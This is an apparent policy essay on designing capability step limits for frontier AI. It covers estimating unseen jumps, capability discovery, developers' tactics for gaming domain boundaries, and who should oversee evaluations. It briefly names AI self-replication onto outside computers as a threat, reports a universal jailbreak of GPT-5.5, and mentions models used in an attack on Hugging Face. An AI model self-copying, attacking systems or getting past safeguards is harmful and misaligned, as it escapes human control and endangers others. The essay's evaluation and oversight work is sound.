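The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking, gives a rough idea of how often jumps will occur in new places. It requires a record of past jumps, with each one assigned to a domain. If the record contains $N$ jumps, and $N_1$ domains appear in it exactly once, then:

$$P(\text{next jump is in a domain not yet in the record}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

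To see why, take one jump out of the record and look for its domain among the others. If the domain isn't there, the jump would have surprised anyone who knew only about the rest. This is true of exactly those jumps whose domain appears once, so the share of surprises is $N_1/N$. Here is an invented record of twelve jumps:

| Domain | Jumps |
|---|---|
| Hacking | 4 |
| Software engineering | 3 |
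| Mathematics | 2 |
| Virology | 1 |
| Persuasion | 1 |
| Cryptanalysis | 1 |

Three domains appear only once, so the chance that the next jump is in a new domain is 3/12, or 25%. This chance is per jump, so if one new model in three has a jump, about one in twelve will have a jump in a new domain. The partition may already include tests for some domains that have never had a jump, which would lower the risk from unlisted domains.

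Twelve cases are very few. If $N_2$ is the number of domains that appear exactly twice, a standard approximation for the error is:

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{N_1}{N}\left(1-\frac{N_1}{N}\right)+\frac{2N_2}{N}\right]}$$

In the example this is about 17 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from zero to nearly 60%. The approximation works best with large samples, so even that range may be too narrow.

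The classification is also arguable. Counting cryptanalysis as hacking lowers the estimate to 2/12, or 17%, so someone who wanted a reassuring figure could get one by merging domains. Moving one of the four hacking jumps into its own domain raises the estimate to 33%, and giving every jump its own domain raises it to 100%.

More seriously, the estimate treats jumps as independent draws with fixed probabilities. Developers choose what to train for, and a success in mathematics may lead them to spend more on mathematics or apply the same method to chemistry. The estimate is also too low, because the record omits jumps that nobody noticed, and people are most likely to miss jumps where they have no tests. A result of 25% is a good reason to pay for a search, but it is too uncertain to write into a rule.

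### An overall measure as a backstop

An index or pretraining loss can respond to a jump in an area nobody has thought of, but only if the jump is enormous or affects many other abilities. In the earlier example, the typical gain was 2 points and the limit was 5. If every 20 points gained in an untested area added one point to the average of the tested areas, the untested area would have to gain more than 60 points to push an otherwise typical model over the limit.

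Loss covers more subjects, but averaging hides a jump in any one of them just as badly. If text about ciphers made up one token in 10,000, and a model's loss on it fell from 1.0 to 0.5, the average loss would fall by 0.00005. OpenAI's loss falls by that much in about three hours at the recent rate that Cotra and Denain estimate, so nobody would notice the drop.

Testers can still use a sharp fall in loss to decide when to search for new abilities, but not where to look. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked in a comment quoted on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

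### Using one model to search another

In automated capability discovery, one model invents tasks for another. For a step limit, testers could proceed like this:

1. Give the proposing model a list of existing tests and ask for tasks unlike them, each with a way to check the answer.
2. Have both the old model and the new one attempt every task.
3. Score the answers and group similar tasks together.
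4. Ask for more tasks in any group where the new model did much better.
5. Retest those groups with fresh tasks to rule out luck.

If a share $a$ of the proposed tasks would reveal the jump, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent tasks reveals it is $1-(1-a)^n$. When $a$ is one in a thousand, 1,000 tasks have a 63% chance of revealing the jump and 3,000 tasks have a 95% chance. The method is therefore well suited to finding a large jump that shows up in short, checkable tasks. If the proposing model never proposes tasks in the area, $a$ is zero and extra tasks don't help.

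Such a search can miss an ability because the model assumes the task is impossible, as happened at first in Anthropic's work on AES. A researcher built a system in which Claude could pose hypotheses and run experiments on its own. In the first runs, Claude concluded that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. The researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible. Claude then rewrote its setup to look for new ideas and, after more encouragement and several days of work, found an improvement. A quick search would have recorded a failure for both the old model and the new one, although the new one had the ability.

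Claude nearly missed the attack on HAWK in a similar way. One of its agents rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second agent found a way to make it work. Automated searches should therefore include repeated attempts, different prompts and some long runs, even if that means covering fewer areas.

### Expert probing

An expert who picks a hard problem and keeps pushing the model to solve it can find a large jump in an area so narrow that an average score would barely change. Researchers found the July attacks this way, and the December discoveries also came from deliberate tests. The testers don't always need to be specialists in the problem's field. The researcher who worked on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography.

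Checking the results is harder. Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code, but checking a subtler speed-up often requires human experts. Even a computer-verified proof can mislead if the theorem is misstated.

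Each of the two main attacks cost about $100,000 in computing at Anthropic's public prices. Probing 100 areas to the same depth would cost about $10 million for each new model, plus the experts' time. A large developer could afford that, but it would have to choose the 100 areas, so it would miss any it hadn't thought of.

Two teams working separately can estimate how much they have both missed. If one team finds jumps in $n_1$ areas, the other in $n_2$, and $m$ of these areas are the same, the total is roughly:

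$$\frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds six areas, the other finds five, and three are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The teams have found eight between them, so about two remain. The formula assumes that an area found by one team is no more likely to be found by the other. Teams that read the same papers and try the same ideas will overlap too much, and the formula will then underestimate how many areas are left.

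### Secret tests, real use and incident reports

An outside tester can keep some task families secret, so the developer can neither train for them nor safely neglect them. GPT-6 Astra's result on InnovationEval probably came largely from memory of a published paper, which shows why tests that have never been public are valuable. A secret family with enough tasks can detect a moderate jump as reliably as a public one. The tester doesn't have to use every family each time. If it draws 5 of 20 families at random for each model, each family has a 25% chance of being used on a given model and a 68% chance of being used at least once in four models.

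Secret test families cover areas that the developer has ignored, but not areas that the tester hasn't thought of. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also record the questions, so the tester must either replace them after each use or run the model somewhere the developer can't see.

Sampling real use can reveal abilities that users discover before testers do. As with automated discovery, if one conversation in 100,000 shows the new ability, reviewers need to sample about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including such a conversation, and they still have to recognise the ability. Sampling works best for abilities that many people use openly, since criminals will disguise what they are doing. A change in what users ask for can also look like a change in what the model can do. Reviewers should sample employees' use as well, because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July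 were unreleased.

Incident reports can catch a jump of almost any size, but only once it has had visible effects. In August, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face attack (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Reports of near misses would be more useful than reports of harm, because they can lead to a new test before anyone gets hurt. But some abilities can be used without producing an incident to report. For example, if somebody used a mathematical weakness to read intercepted messages, the victims might never find out. The companies' decision to tell the US government promptly about their discoveries is a better model for such abilities, since it didn't depend on an attack.

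### What to assume about untested areas

A step limit also needs a default for areas where nobody has measured the step. One option is to assume that capabilities in those areas haven't changed and let the model proceed. The other is to hold the model back until a broad search finds no jumps.

Treating untested areas as unchanged keeps the rule clear and avoids delaying models over dangers that nobody can name. But it also discourages developers from writing new tests, since any new test could delay their own models. A developer that builds a cryptanalysis benchmark might find a jump and have to stop, while a rival with an equally capable model but no such benchmark could carry on.

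Holding a model back puts the burden on the developer to look, but no search can show that there is nothing to find. Let $u$ be the chance that a model has an unlisted jump and $s$ the chance that the search would detect one. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of a jump is:

$$\frac{u(1-s)}{1-us}$$

If $u$ is one in twelve, as in the Good–Turing example, a search that can detect half of all jumps but finds none lowers the chance from 8.3% to 4.3%. If the search can detect nine in ten, the chance falls to 0.9%. The result depends almost entirely on $s$, which a developer is likely to overestimate. An outside tester could measure $s$ by secretly training a narrow ability into a copy of the model and checking whether the search team finds it. Planted abilities may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured $s$ may be too high.

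A developer that may release a model only when the search finds nothing has a reason to search badly. Rivals may also make the same discovery during the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses. That is a stronger argument against halting research than against delaying a release, since both companies continued to test unreleased models while restricting access to what they had found.

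By default, the developer should probably hold the model back until it completes a search of fixed size, with an outside tester choosing some of the areas and planting abilities to check whether the search finds them. If the search finds nothing, the developer could release the model gradually. If it suspects a jump, it would retest the model with new tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported a precedent for gradual release, in which OpenAI would at first limit Astra's most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers. The search should come before both wide internal use and release, and it should be most demanding when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it can't withdraw them later.

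## Writing the division down and revising it

The domains, the weights, the comparison model and the default for untested areas work only if the developer commits to them before seeing any results. A developer whose model has just breached a limit can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding argument for changing them. The division should therefore be written down, with a version number and rules for revising it.

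### Threats, skills and task families in one document

One document can divide capabilities in all three ways, using threats to determine where limits apply, task families for measurement, and skills for early warning.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are still behind the frontier, sets one threshold for general capability and others for particular hazards. Stricter measures take effect if a developer's most advanced model exceeds any of these thresholds or has had unusually heavy training on biological data. The thresholds apply to a model's level of capability, not to how far it advances beyond earlier models, but a limit on advances could have the same structure.

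Biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous replication are among the threats that METR found in companies' policies. Suppose a developer has four task families and matches them to these threats:

| Threat | Skills it needs | Task families that test it |
|---|---|---|
| A small group breaks into well-defended networks | Planning, coding, noticing mistakes | Finding unpublished software flaws; attacking a closed network |
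| A novice makes a known pathogen | Biological knowledge, interpreting images, noticing mistakes | Troubleshooting virology experiments |
| A model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running | Planning, coding, long-term memory | None |
| None | Planning, vocabulary | Making crosswords |

No test covers the threat of self-copying, so the developer must either build one or record the area as untested, in which case the default for untested areas applies. Crossword scores shouldn't count towards any limit, because they don't correspond to a threat. The developer could drop the crossword test, or keep it as an easy-to-run measure of planning if crossword scores have tended to rise before hacking scores.

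The tests in a filled cell may cover only part of the threat. Troubleshooting questions measure whether a model can give good advice, but a novice also has to do the laboratory work. The developer should compare the families with each step of the threat model, starting with the current bottleneck.

Testers can use the skills column to decide where to look after a general improvement. Planning is relevant to both network attacks and self-copying, so a jump in planning should lead to closer tests of both, even if neither has breached a limit. The safety organisation Apollo Research describes "but for" skills, without which a model could not take a certain action. These are the most useful skills to list, because gaining a missing one could suddenly make a threat possible. But a model with the right tools may not need a skill that looks essential, so a low skill score is not a good reason to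 skip the tests for a threat.

A family such as software engineering, which is relevant to several threats, should belong to only one domain so that a single gain doesn't count as several breaches. The document can list the other threats beside the family and require testers to check them after a breach.

### Fixing the rules before the results

The order of work matters because each stage limits what a developer can change later:

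1. Before training ends, fix the domains, task families, weights, scale, comparison model and alarm rules, including how many retests the developer may run.
2. Apply the draft to past pairs of models and see which known jumps it would have caught.
3. Correct the draft, then publish it along with the results from the past models.
4. Apply it to the new model exactly as published, and save any improvements for the next version.

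The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers with safety frameworks already specify in advance which capabilities they will look for. A step limit also requires specifying the weights and comparison model in advance. Since developers often test models during training, the safest deadline for doing so is before anyone has seen a score from a nearly finished version.

The published document should include the number of tasks in each family but not the tasks themselves, which could leak into training data. It should also list the known jumps that the partition would have missed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that companies report their use of computing power first in the safety framework that Californian law requires, then through a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. The same approach would work here too. Dean and Larsen expect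 a company's chief executive and board to check figures in such a channel more carefully, to be sure they aren't lying.

### Trying the partition on past models

Past models show what a partition would have done in practice. Three drafts, each with a 15-point limit in every domain, would have given these results for jumps described earlier:

| Past pair | Largest known gain | One domain for coding and science together | Separate domains for coding and science | Coding, science and hacking |
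|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 19.7 in science | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| o3-mini to o3 | 19.8 in coding | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessor | 48 in hacking | Missed unless the average also jumped | Missed unless coding or science also jumped | Caught |

A limit on pretraining loss would have missed a different advance, the 70-point gain in on-the-spot reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It could have detected the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, which Don't Worry About the Vase calls huge.

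A trial like this should also include pairs without a known jump. They show how many false alarms the partition would have caused and how much models usually gain, which helps set the limits.

Catching every past jump proves less than it seems to. If a partition catches all $n$ jumps in the record, and each is an independent test, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is:

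$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For five jumps this is 45%, and for twelve it is 22%. The record is also biased in the partition's favour, because people often create a domain after a jump has drawn attention to it. A fairer test would use boundaries based only on what people knew at the end of 2025 and apply them to the jumps of 2026. The threat lists of that time would have covered hacking but not mathematics.

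Published scores may also be too imprecise for this purpose. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. A 5-point step between two models with intervals that wide could easily be noise. Developers should therefore keep old models in working order, so that testers can run the same tests on the old and new models.

### Ways around the boundaries

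Kaplan's objection that a limit on loss is easy to game applies to some extent to any score. Domains add further opportunities, because a developer can change a result by moving tests as well as by changing the model. The examples below use the 5-point limit from the earlier 24-family example, or the 15-point limit where the steps are larger:

| Tactic | Example | Counter-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add easy tests | Three extra families that both models already solve cut a domain's gain from 8 points to 4.6 | Fix the weights until the next version |
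| Split a gain across domains | Four related families that each gain 14 points breach the limit together but pass in separate domains | Have an outside body assign tests, and keep a lower overall limit |
| Release many small steps | Five steps of 14 points add up to 70 | Add a cumulative limit over a year |
| Choose a convenient comparison model | A new model gains 22 points over the last general model but only 2 over a hacking specialist | Name one comparison model for every domain in advance |

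In the first example, the domain has four families, with gains of 26, 2, 2 and 2 points, for an average of 8. Adding three families with no gain lowers the average to 4.6 without removing the hard test or changing its score. With fixed weights, testers can still run the new tests, but the results don't count towards the limit until the next version.

In the second example, each of the four related families shares a domain with three others that gain 2 points, so each of those domains gains exactly 5 points and passes. The average gain across all 24 families is 4 points, which would exceed an overall limit of 3.5. This kind of split would be less likely if an outside body assigned tests to domains. The AI Futures Project also recommends including some private benchmarks in any measure of capability.

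Comparing each model with the last fully assessed one doesn't fully solve the problem of small steps, because a developer with a fast assessment process could still reset the baseline several times a year. A cumulative limit adds a comparison with the model that served as the baseline twelve months earlier:

$$S_d(M_{\text{new}}) - S_d(M_{\text{year ago}}) \le Y_d$$

With a yearly limit $Y_d$ of 30 points, a developer could take two 14-point steps but not a third. This closes a loophole, but it also turns a limit on the size of steps into a limit on speed. Software time horizons now double about 3.3 times a year, so a yearly limit of two doublings would slow progress considerably. Anyone who proposes a yearly limit should therefore defend it as a way to slow progress.

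The small-step problem also affects the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, which would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait covers every incremental improvement. The delay would presumably be shorter if small improvements didn't count as significant. A developer might also upgrade the tools and software around a model without calling the result a new model, so the document should define a new version by what the whole system can do.

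Dean and Larsen warn that some misreporting can happen without explicit deception, because people work towards a target. A researcher may use one of these tactics in good faith, for instance by adding easy tests to make a benchmark more complete. The counter-rules should therefore apply automatically, without proof of an intention to cheat.

### Drawing a category under pressure

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a similar problem. They want to restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, so they need to define which activities count. Their categories cover uses of computing power, not the abilities of models, but their criteria for a good definition are useful for both:

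- Restricting the activities in the category should substantially slow AI progress.
- This should remain true even if companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the category.
- Reasonable experts should largely agree on what belongs in it, even if they disagree about how much a particular activity improves AI.

Counting all of a company's work as capabilities activity would meet all three criteria, but Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their computing power for safety research and for serving customers, which spreads power and information more widely. They accept that the boundary will be fuzzy, and they think it is much better to restrict some harmless work than to exempt work that speeds up AI progress.

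The same preference makes sense for dangerous abilities, but a borderline test needs different treatment from a borderline activity. Counting an extra activity makes a cap on computing power stricter, whereas adding an extra test to a hacking domain may loosen the limit, because the domain's score is an average. A doubtful family of tests should therefore have its own limit, as strict as the one for the dangerous domain, even though this will cause some extra false alarms.

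Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. That doesn't carry over, since a narrow ability can be very dangerous even if only one small family of tests measures it.

Testers can check their criterion about expert agreement by having several experts separately assign the same families to domains, using only the written rules. If the experts often disagree about whether a family belongs to hacking or AI research, the rules need clearer wording, or both domains need the stricter limit. The experts should include someone from outside the company, because colleagues may share unwritten assumptions.

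Outsiders can also check a sample of the classifications. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they have classified as unrelated to capabilities. Companies could do the same with tests that don't count towards any limit. If 10% of those tests should have counted, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance falls to 45%, so the check is much better at catching widespread misclassification than at catching a few tests that were deliberately left out.

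### Splitting, merging, adding and retiring domains

A developer should split a domain when one family repeatedly gains much more than the others, or when its parts need different safeguards. It should merge two domains only if their gains have risen together across many pairs of models and the same response would suit both. If the only problem is too many false alarms, the developer should add tasks or improve the retest instead.

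An incident, a surprising result or a better threat model may justify adding a domain. Retiring one should be harder. OpenAI removed persuasion in the same year that Google DeepMind added manipulation, which shows that companies can reach opposite decisions about similar threats. A good reason to retire a domain is that the harm is no longer possible, for example because everyone has replaced the vulnerable software. If the only problem is that the tests are poor, the domain should stay on the list, marked as untested.

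Individual tests become obsolete much faster than domains. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark. Scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023 and 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Companies have since stopped reporting their results.

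A step limit stops working well before then. Testers should replace a test once the comparison model's score plus the limit exceeds the highest attainable score:

$$S_d(M_{\text{old}}) + L_d > S_{\text{max}}$$

With a ceiling of 93 and a limit of 5 points, MMLU would have needed a replacement as soon as a comparison model scored above 88. GPT-4o did, so its successors could not have breached the limit on MMLU, however much more capable they were.

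### Keeping scores comparable

New tests can make it impossible to tell a better model from an easier or harder exam. The solution is to test the same models under the old and new versions. Suppose three past models and one new model score as follows:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 35 |
| C | 70 | 50 |
| New model | 80 | 75 |

Among the past models, 10 points on the old version correspond to 15 on the new one, so a 15-point limit becomes 22.5 points. The new model has gained 10 points over model C on the old version, which is within the limit, but 25 on the new version, which exceeds it. Perhaps scores on the old tests were already close to the maximum, or the new tests measure something that the old ones left out. During a changeover, exceeding the limit on either version should therefore count as a breach.

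Three models are too few for a reliable conversion, and the new model's score is outside the range they cover. More past models would help, as would keeping some tasks the same in both versions. The unofficial notes *Epoch AI* give an example of too little overlap. Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but too little data links the internal and public results to compare the two indices' scores directly.

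Small technical changes can also make the measurements in a series incomparable. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the company's published losses may not correct for this. If they don't, part of the apparent change in loss comes from the change in units.

There should also be a rule for when revisions take effect. Changes that make the division stricter, such as adding a domain, could take effect immediately, but changes that loosen it should wait until after the next model's assessment, so that no developer can weaken a limit just before its own model would breach it.

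### Who should decide

Developers know their models best and can test them during training. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on this knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. This allows methods to change quickly as AI changes. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

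But a developer that chooses its own domains has a conflict of interest. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Even a long report would not reveal a jump in a domain that the company left out.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for someone else, could reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could see unreleased models and notice when someone moved a test. However, the company can withdraw their access if the arrangement is voluntary.

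Outside testers without enough access may be unable to settle even a narrow question. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on the company's claim.

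Regulators can require access, apply the same domains to every company and enforce the result. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the Office still has to work with definitions that come partly from the companies. She proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions behind safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Companies could still make those decisions differently, but outsiders could see and compare them.

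The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use rules that depend on judgement to punish a company it dislikes. A government that controlled the partition could do this by adding a domain in which only that company's new model had advanced sharply. As a partial remedy, the group's proposal for risk assessment would average several assessors' estimates and give each assessor the same weight for every company. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because he considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

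The work is probably best split among a regulator, developers and independent evaluators. The regulator would set a minimum list of domains and enforce the limits. Developers would propose task families and could add domains, but not remove any. Independent evaluators with guaranteed access would assign the tests, keep some of them secret and approve new versions.

### Questions for judging a partition

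- Does every threat have a test for its current bottleneck, and does every test have a purpose?
- How large a jump in one task family could stay within its domain's limit?
- What is the overall false-alarm rate, and has anyone checked the error estimates?
- Which past jumps would the partition have caught, including jumps that happened after its authors chose the domains?
- Who chose the weights and the comparison model, and had they already seen the new model's results?
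- How much could a developer's models gain in a year without breaching any limit?
- What happens when an area has no test, or when a test is too easy to show a breach?
- Who can change the partition, and how soon does a looser rule take effect?
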